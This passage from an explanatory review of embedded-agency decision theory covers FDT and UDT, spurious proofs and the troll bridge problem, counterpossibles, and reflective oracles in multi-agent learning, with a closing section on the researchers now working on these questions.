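Cooperators do end up richer, but defenders of CDT reply that some situations reward irrational people, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) report in *Functional Decision Theory*. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which Lewis showed to have the same structure as the dilemma between copies. A reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. The contents of the closed box are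 fixed before the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. People who take one box tend to be rich because the predictor expected them to do so, and their choice did not put the money there.

The defenders compare this with an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would be good news, because it would suggest that the agent has no lesion, but it would not prevent cancer. Most people accept that the agent may as well smoke. Cooperating with a copy looks like the same mistake as giving up smoking, because the agent chooses an action for what it indicates rather than what it causes.

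Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a copy computes the agent's decision, whereas a lesion does not. If two working calculators both add 6288 and 1048, neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one showing 7336 and the other showing something else. They also consider the reward fair because it depends on what the agent does, not on which theory it follows.

This is a good reply to the comparison with smoking, but it does not defeat the original argument. A defender of CDT can agree that the copies' choices will match and still deny that either choice causes the other. The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice, and the payoffs alone cannot settle that.

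CDT also has an awkward feature, whoever is right about the dilemma. A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code before the copying will make itself a cooperator, because this causes the copy to cooperate too. It will refuse the same change if offered it after the copying. Soares and Fallenstein consider it a flaw that CDT tells an agent to stop following CDT. Some causal decision theorists accept the result and hold that rational choices can be inconsistent over time.

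### A graph with a node for the algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein first try to formalise UDT by extending Pearl's graphs. The agent's algorithm gets a node of its own, with arrows to both players' actions. The agent sets this node to each possible output in turn, works out the effects and picks the output with the highest expected payoff.

The opponent need not be an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein mention an AI whose programmers can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. They also describe an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise, for which the graph needs an extra node to represent chance. They don't calculate the result, but it follows from the payoffs above:

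- Cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6.
- Defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

The agent should therefore cooperate. The two options are equal when the opponent matches the agent 75 per cent of the time, and defecting is better below that.

The graph is hard to build from a detailed description of the world, because such a description is about molecules rather than algorithms. One would have to recognise that two physical systems run the same algorithm even if their programs are in different languages or someone has deliberately disguised one of them. For the 80 per cent opponent, one would have to find the partial link as well as exact copies.

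Even with the right nodes, it is unclear how changing one should affect the others. If the agent's algorithm had a different output, a program that copies it would act differently too. It is less clear whether the change would also affect a program that usually makes the same decisions without referring to the agent, or a rival that relies on a rough model of it. Soares and Fallenstein have no general account of how changing one mathematical fact would affect the rest.

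### Searching for proofs

Their second attempt doesn't use the graph. The whole environment, including the agent, is a program E() that outputs the agent's payoff, and the agent is a program A() that outputs an action. UDT looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = this action, then E() = this payoff". The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. Nobody has to locate the agent's copies in advance, because any proof about the payoff has to take them into account.

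The algorithm has four steps:

1. List the possible payoffs from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best payoff, go through the actions in a fixed order and check whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff.
3. Return the first action for which there is such a proof.
4. If there is no proof for any action and payoff, return the alphabetically first action.

Checking that no proof exists requires a halting oracle, so this defines the best choice but is not a practical method. In the dilemma between copies, the search ends at the third check.

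| Payoff | Action | Does PA prove that the action gives this payoff? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cooperate | No: the copy would cooperate too, giving 2 |
| 3 | Defect | No: the copy would defect too, giving 1 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Yes, so the algorithm returns "cooperate" |

UDT can give the wrong answer when it evaluates a different agent. Suppose an agent can choose High, Med or Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, and its program always outputs Low. PA can easily prove that this agent never picks Med. In formal logic, an "if–then" statement is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. "If the agent picks Med, the payoff is 3" is therefore true, and PA proves it. If UDT checks Med before High, it finds this proof and wrongly returns Med as the agent's best action.

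Such a proof is spurious because it depends only on the agent never taking the action, not on the action's effects. In the longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. It is hard to say what "if it chose High" means for something that simple.

### Why the algorithm can evaluate itself

The failure disappears when the agent being evaluated is the UDT algorithm itself. Suppose PA proved that this agent never takes some action X. PA would then also prove that X leads to the best possible payoff. The algorithm looks for proofs about the best payoff first, so it would find this one and return X, unless it had already found a proof that another action leads to that payoff.

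If the agent returned X, PA would have proved something false, which Soares and Fallenstein assume does not happen. If it returned the other action, it would really get the best payoff, because it would be taking that action. So either the agent gets the best possible payoff or PA cannot prove that it avoids any action, in which case there are no spurious proofs to mislead it. This also justifies the "no" for defecting in the table, because if PA could prove that the agent never defects, it could also prove that defecting pays 3.

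The order of the search is essential, as Benson-Tilsen (2014) shows in *UDT with Known Search Order*. In an earlier version of the algorithm, by Vladimir Slepnev, the agent finds one proof about each action and then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Suppose it can choose between $5 and $10, and knows that it would find any proof of "taking the $10 pays nothing" before the correct proof about the $10. It can then talk itself out of the larger sum:

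1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
2. PA then proves that it does not take the $10, and hence, spuriously, that taking the $10 pays nothing.
3. The agent finds that proof first, compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5.

These steps show that if PA proves the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, whenever PA can prove "if PA proves S, then S is true", it can prove S. PA therefore proves that the agent takes the $5, and the agent does take it.

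Vladimir Nesov's remedy was to have the agent first look for a proof that it will not take some action and, if it finds one, immediately take that action. This is known as "playing chicken with the universe". Searching for the best payoff first has much the same effect, and Benson-Tilsen proves that, for this class of agents, no other search order guarantees the best result. The drawback is that the agent has to stop itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen adds that it is unclear whether the agent would keep such a rule if it could edit its own code.

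Soares and Fallenstein list other problems this leaves unsolved. If chance affects the payoff, there may be no proof that an action leads to any particular result. PA may also be too weak to settle what happens, especially if other agents are searching for proofs about this one. The natural alternative is to calculate expected payoffs conditional on A() = X, but this brings back EDT's problem, because the condition has probability zero whenever the agent does not choose X.

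A game from Slepnev shows that being a good predictor can even be a disadvantage. A person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The person knows that the agent can simulate people perfectly, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

### The troll and the bridge

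Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents a harder case, based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying away. But if the agent crosses and PA proves a contradiction, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Almost nobody doubts that PA is consistent, so crossing should be safe.

The agent chooses the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If it crosses despite having proved that crossing gives −10, it must also have proved that crossing gives a better payoff. PA would then be inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing gives −10, crossing does give −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing gives −10, so the agent doesn't cross.

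Staying off the bridge is defensible for an agent that acts only on proof, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded is odd. Demski's version with probabilities makes the mistake clearer, because the agent refuses to cross even when the penalty for an explosion is only 0.000001.

According to Demski, the same problem can arise even for an agent that uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The agent can cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, until it discovers the argument above and stops.

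All of Demski's examples involve some version of the rule that makes an agent play chicken. The rule prevents spurious proofs but also lets the troll's trap work. Researchers had also considered treating an implication as a real "what if" when its proof is short. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample very similar to the troll's bridge. Agents with some separate notion of "what would happen if" can cross easily, as Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), but someone still has to supply that notion.

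### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the idea behind UDT into functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. It cooperates with its copy and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, like an EDT agent, but smokes in the lesion case, like a CDT agent.

FDT's equation differs from CDT's in two ways. An FDT agent sets the node for its decision function instead of the node for its physical action. It also responds to an observation by switching to the node for its function's output given that observation, whereas a CDT agent updates its probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that could work out what the world would be like if any given mathematical statement were true. They could not define one, so they assume that the agent already has a correct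 graph of how mathematical facts depend on one another. They call finding that graph perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Their solution therefore uses the graphical approach attempted in 2015 but leaves its main difficulty unsolved. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also gets copies to cooperate by building the possible links between agents into its model.

Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented FDT in a leading philosophy journal in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They too accepted that FDT needs a more developed theory of counterpossibles, as Kocurek (2024) points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*.

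Some philosophers also reject FDT's advice. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the $1,000,000, under FDT it should still leave the $1,000 behind, because agents who would take both boxes usually find the large one empty. In his published referee's report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the theory is wrong and explains why it has struggled to win over academic philosophers.

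### Are all counterpossibles true?

On the usual account, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and Lewis, "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true when B holds in the relevant possible worlds where A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the statement can't be false. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, accepts the consequence that every counterpossible is true.

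Daniel Nolan's best-known counterexample concerns the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. The claim that sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if Hobbes had secretly succeeded seems plainly false, since they would never have known. Nolan and others therefore add impossible worlds to the possible ones, so that a counterpossible can be false. Williamson replies that the claim about the children is true and only seems false because people judge such sentences by a rule of thumb that sometimes fails. The usual account is also simpler and fits well with the rest of the theory of possibility.

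Williamson's view would give UDT and FDT no basis for comparing actions. On that view, if an agent's algorithm in fact outputs "cooperate", then "if it had output 'defect', the agent would have got 3" and "if it had output 'defect', the agent would have got 0" are both true. The always-Low agent runs into the same problem in formal logic. Soares and Fallenstein, however, think that some counterpossibles are informative. For example, it would still seem sensible to say that much internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every puzzle whose solution is easy to check were also easy to solve), even after a proof that P and NP differ.

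To make decisions, an agent needs more than a logic in which counterpossibles can be false. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) separates worlds that break the laws of metaphysics from worlds that break the laws of logic, which allows normal reasoning about what would follow if gold had atomic number 50. But the logic takes as given a function that picks out the worlds relevant to each supposition. An agent would need to know what that function is to work out what would happen if its algorithm had a different output.

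Kocurek, who favours CDT, argues that the problem arises less often than FDT's supporters suppose. "My algorithm outputs 'defect'" can mean that the particular function I use has a different output from its actual one, which is impossible. It can also mean that whatever algorithm I use outputs "defect", which could be true if I used a different algorithm. Kocurek thinks this second, ordinary reading is probably enough to give FDT's usual answers. The impossible reading matters only if the agent is certain that it would use exactly the same function whatever the output.

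People rarely know their own decision procedures that well, but an AI with access to its source code might. Soares and Fallenstein's deterministic agents are like this, so Kocurek's distinction does not solve their problem. For such agents, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean. With suitable new meanings, "2 + 2 = 5" can be true without any impossible world, and the agent can work out what else would then be true. This preserves the ordinary rules of probability, but the agent still has to know which of the countless reinterpretations are reasonable. Kocurek suggests there may be no universal answer, and that artificial agents could learn by trial which assumptions about these links work best in typical situations.

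## Reflective oracles from 2016 to 2026

Reflective AIXI can be expected to play a Nash equilibrium only if it learns that it shares its world with other agents like it. Game theorists had already asked when players can learn this about one another, a question known as the grain of truth problem.

### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees every move, but does not know the others' strategies. It starts with beliefs about those strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays the best reply to what it believes. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone. Their proof requires each player's initial beliefs to contain a "grain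 of truth", which means they give some probability, however small, to what the others really do.

Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is to cooperate until a defection seems likely soon, and then defect first. This is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's actual strategy is one the other considers possible. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider.

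Adding the missing strategy does not help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that if player 2 adds player 1's best reply to its list of possibilities, player 2's beliefs change, and so does its own best reply. The new reply may not be on player 1's list. If player 1 adds it, player 1's best reply changes, and so on.

A list of all possible strategies is too long to give each one a positive probability. The computable strategies are few enough, but the best reply to beliefs about them is generally not computable and so is not on the list. AIXI has this problem with other AIXIs. A solution needs a list that contains the best replies to beliefs about the strategies on it.

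### An oracle that a program can approach

Leike and colleagues built such a list in 2016. It contains every strategy that a machine can compute with one fixed reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. The list includes all ordinary programs. It also includes the best replies, because an agent can compare two actions by asking the oracle a single question.

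They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can get closer and closer to their answers but can't determine how close it is. The program works with partial oracles. A partial oracle at level k answers only the first k questions on a fixed list and rounds its answers to a grid that becomes finer at each level. To test it, the program runs the machines in those questions for k steps, stops any that query the oracle about a question further down the list, and adds up the probabilities of their outputs. This test takes finite time and shows whether the partial oracle's answers already break the rules.

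The program then searches for a partial oracle at the next level that extends the current one and passes the test. If there is none, it goes back and tries another. Because each level has finitely many options and a true reflective oracle is known to exist, the program revises each level finitely many times and then settles, although an observer cannot tell when it has settled. Each stage is a finite approximation, but the proof does not show how much computation a good approximation needs.

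A reflective oracle therefore cannot serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a machine could use it to calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer about the machine itself, instead of querying the oracle for that answer. The calculation would involve no randomness, so the machine could reliably do the opposite of the oracle's prediction. The randomness in the oracle's answers removes the information needed to decide which programs halt.

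### Learning a game nobody has explained

Kalai and Lehrer's players know what game they are playing, but reflective AIXI does not, so a grain of truth is not enough to guarantee that it reaches an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues show this with a game of matching pennies in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. Each could sometimes do better by switching, but each starts out almost certain that any departure from its routine will bring zero reward forever. Neither player ever tests this belief, so they never correct it or reach an equilibrium.

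Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then updates its beliefs and picks again. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a lever is deadly and a 10 per cent chance that it gives a large reward. If death is bad enough, an agent that averages over its hypotheses will never pull the lever, while a Thompson sampler will pull it about one time in ten.

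The length of each trial depends on how much the agent cares about the future. If each reward is worth 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier, a trial must last seven steps to cover at least half the value of the future. The theorem requires the share of value left uncovered to shrink towards zero over time, so with this discounting the trials become longer.

The main result of 2016 is that Thompson samplers with a shared reflective oracle converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable game, even if they start without knowing the game. For every ε, the probability that an agent is playing within ε of its best reply approaches 1. With the right oracle, the samplers' strategies are also limit-computable.

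This guarantee compares an agent only with the best anyone could do from the agent's present position, so even an agent that has pulled a deadly lever can satisfy it. The agents also need not learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

### Completing the 2016 proof

The 2016 paper treated the simpler case, in which Bayesian players know the game, as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that this step lacked a proof. The 2016 paper did not explicitly construct the class of strategies that the theorem needs. It also wrongly stated that the players must know that the others are Bayesian. Leike and Jessica Taylor worked on both papers.

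The missing piece was a strategy on the list that is a mixture of all the strategies on it. A player can use this mixture to model an unknown opponent. The difficulty is computing the probability of the next move, which is the mixture's probability for the history including that move divided by its probability for the history so far. If the weights come from the length of the shortest description, a program can only approximate both probabilities from below. Underestimating the denominator makes the ratio too large, so the result is unreliable.

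Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that refers to itself. It approximates the numerator from below, and for the denominator it queries the oracle for the probability that the program itself gives the history so far. The oracle works from the program's description, so the program never has to run itself. The result may differ slightly from the original mixture, but it still gives each listed strategy's moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives them, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. The method also handles the weights that the 2015 rejection sampling could not. Thompson sampling still needs weights that add up to 1 and that a machine with the oracle can calculate to any chosen accuracy.

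In repeated matching pennies, Bayesian players who care mainly about the present round therefore choose heads or tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising, because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply. In the reflective setting, that reply may not be among the listed strategies, and the oracle randomizes when two actions are equally good.

Earlier theorems had suggested that no such solution could exist. John Nachbar had shown that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once. The first three are that players learn to predict each other, that they always have a nearly best reply available, and that simple changes to a strategy, such as renaming the actions, do not lead outside the class. The fourth is that for every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the random one makes fairly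 often. The reflective class does not meet the fourth condition. In round t, one of its strategies uses the oracle to find which move machine number t is more likely to make, and then makes the opposite move. Every deterministic machine has a number, so each one makes a move in some round that this strategy would never make in that round.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young had also pointed out that if one adds a tiny random amount to each payoff in matching pennies, the two actions almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle also determines how to divide the probability that a machine loops, which influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two actions exactly equal in value.

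This answers Foster and Young, but the answer depends heavily on the shared oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

The assumption is more natural for an agent that predicts only itself. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which has beliefs about its own strategy as well as its environment. It predicts how it will behave later and picks the action that looks best given that prediction, instead of planning its whole future. Some practical systems also plan less by learning to predict what their own planning would choose. Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI, but their argument requires its real strategy to be among those it considers, and they had not found a class of strategies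 for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues show that it holds for the reflective class. They leave open another technical condition of the argument, which concerns how the agent would behave in situations its strategy never leads to.

### When an agent's actions are part of the data

Ordinary AIXI is like someone playing a video game. It sees the screen and presses the buttons, but nothing in the game produces the button presses. The simplest way to make it an embedded agent, one that is part of its world, is to have a Solomonoff predictor predict both actions and percepts (the observations and rewards the agent receives) in a single alternating sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this design joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

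Wyeth and Hutter prove that the joint predictor can fail in a simple world where each percept copies the last action. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the whole run of percepts falls towards zero. With ordinary AIXI's predictor, that probability stays above some positive number, because copying is one of its hypotheses about the environment. The joint predictor's hypotheses must also predict the actions, so one that predicts the copying perfectly can lose weight to others that happened to predict the actions better.

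The theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because joint AIXI's hypotheses don't include its own choices, so little can be said about them in advance. But joint AIXI might never choose the sequence of actions that fools it. It is still an open question whether it learns to behave well when it picks its own actions.

A small change, normalising the predictor's probabilities, also removes this failure. The raw Solomonoff probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Normalisation rescales them to add up to 1, so probabilities of 0.6 for a 1 and 0.2 for a 0 become 0.75 and 0.25. The normalised predictor learns any deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance.

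Reflective AIXI does not have this problem, because the machine that produces its actions is of the same kind as its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter call it an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embedded agency. They especially value the limit-computable oracle, which allows a program to approximate reflective AIXI and give a provisional answer whenever it is stopped. They name one "serious" limitation, that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power. An agent with unlimited computing power would gain nothing by making its own calculations faster, so it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself.

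### Learning half a pattern

Kusum showed in August 2026 that the reflective predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence, such as "every even bit repeats the one before". The other bits can come from anywhere, including an adversary.

The proof uses a hybrid hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and uses the reflective predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The reflective predictor is one of its own hypotheses, so the hybrid is also one of the predictor's hypotheses. The predictor's total surprise, measured in bits, can therefore exceed the hybrid's by only a limited amount. The whole difference comes from the places where the rule applies, because their forecasts are the same elsewhere. If describing the hybrid takes 50 bits, including overheads, the predictor can give the correct copied bit a probability of 50 per cent or less at most 50 times, however long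 the sequence. The argument does not work for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor, because its forecasts are too hard to compute to be among its own hypotheses.

The reflective predictor can also learn partial rules that involve chance. If a rule gives the next bit a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 of being 1, the predictor's forecasts approach that range. It is still unknown whether the ordinary predictor with normalisation can learn such rules. Kusum also proves that the reflective predictor is well calibrated on every sequence. If it keeps making forecasts of around 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of them come true in the long run.

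### Agents that treat their choices as evidence

In November 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, took self-prediction further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They studied how AI systems learn alongside others that are also learning. Each agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each describing both the agent's behaviour and its environment. Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, but in the new design an agent's own action can change its beliefs about the environment, including the other agents in it.

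A prisoner's dilemma against a copy shows the difference. Suppose the agent is fairly sure, but not certain, that its opponent is a copy, and gives the four possible outcomes these probabilities:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With the payoffs used earlier, the agent gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if it alone defects and 0 if it alone cooperates. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the opponent's gives the opponent a 0.5 chance of cooperating whatever it does. It expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it defects. The new agent reasons evidentially, calculating the payoff it would expect if it learned that it had taken each action. If it cooperates, the opponent cooperates with probability 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and the expected payoff is 1.6. If it defects, that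 probability is 0.2 and the expected payoff is 1.4, so it cooperates.

The reflective agents of 2015 would defect here, however well they predicted each other, because each holds the other's choice fixed.

One can measure the strength of the link between an agent and its environment by dividing the probability that the agent's strategy and the environment occur together by the product of their separate probabilities, then taking the logarithm. In the table, a matching pair has a probability of 0.4, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the choices were independent, so the link is log₂(1.6), or about 0.68 bits. If the strategy and environment are independent in every universe the agent considers, the new agent behaves like an ordinary one.

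Meulemans and colleagues argue that an ideal reasoner should expect such links. A universe with two copies of a program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, because the copied program has to be described only once. Solomonoff's weights favour short descriptions, and the team proves that under these weights an agent's strategy always carries some information about its environment. This does not guarantee cooperation, because the link may be too weak.

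Evidential decision theory can't evaluate actions that have probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the agent to give every possible history a nonzero probability, which it does if one of the universes it considers behaves completely at random. The agent can then evaluate every action, but the results may not be sensible. An agent that is almost sure it will cooperate has to judge defection by the unlikely universes in which it defects, and those may be unusual in other ways, as in the earlier cosmic ray example.

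The team chose evidential reasoning because it allows cooperation that causal decision theory rules out, and because it suits current AI models, which estimate what is likely to follow a given sequence of text or actions. They set functional decision theory aside because they considered it hard to formalise for agents that make a series of decisions. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, July 2025) had already combined evidential reasoning with a reflective-oracle version of Solomonoff induction.

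The new agents need a new kind of equilibrium, because in a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is the best reply when the others are held fixed. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each strategy is the best reply given the real similarities between the players. In a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, it only has to be the best reply given that player's beliefs about those similarities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximate subjective equilibria in repeated games, provided their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Convergence to an objective embedded equilibrium requires further conditions. Players may therefore settle into cooperation or defection because of beliefs about each other that they never test.

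To supply the grain of truth, the team extended reflective oracles to these agents and also developed an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which they proved exists. An agent with a reflective oracle has to construct its predictor from the oracle's answers, whereas the inductor is itself a universal predictor. The programs among its hypotheses can consult it, so it can make consistent predictions about worlds whose inhabitants use the same inductor to predict each other.

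They also studied agents that plan only k steps ahead and assume they will then act as they usually do. Once such an agent has learned that it usually plans k steps, its choices in effect look 2k steps ahead. It then learns to predict this better behaviour, so its choices look even further ahead. Under some further assumptions, it comes to act like an agent that plans without limit.

### Who does this work now

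Besides the Google team, much of the current work comes from AIXI Labs, a safety organisation announced in July 2026. Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar mentored Kusum's project there. AIXI Labs plans to study risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI and then test the results on agents built from language models. Its open questions include how limits on computation affect the preference for simple hypotheses, and how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve. MIRI is no longer at the centre of this research. Taylor is now at the Median Group and Leike is at Anthropic. AIXI Labs compares its long-term aims to MIRI's "historical" research mission.
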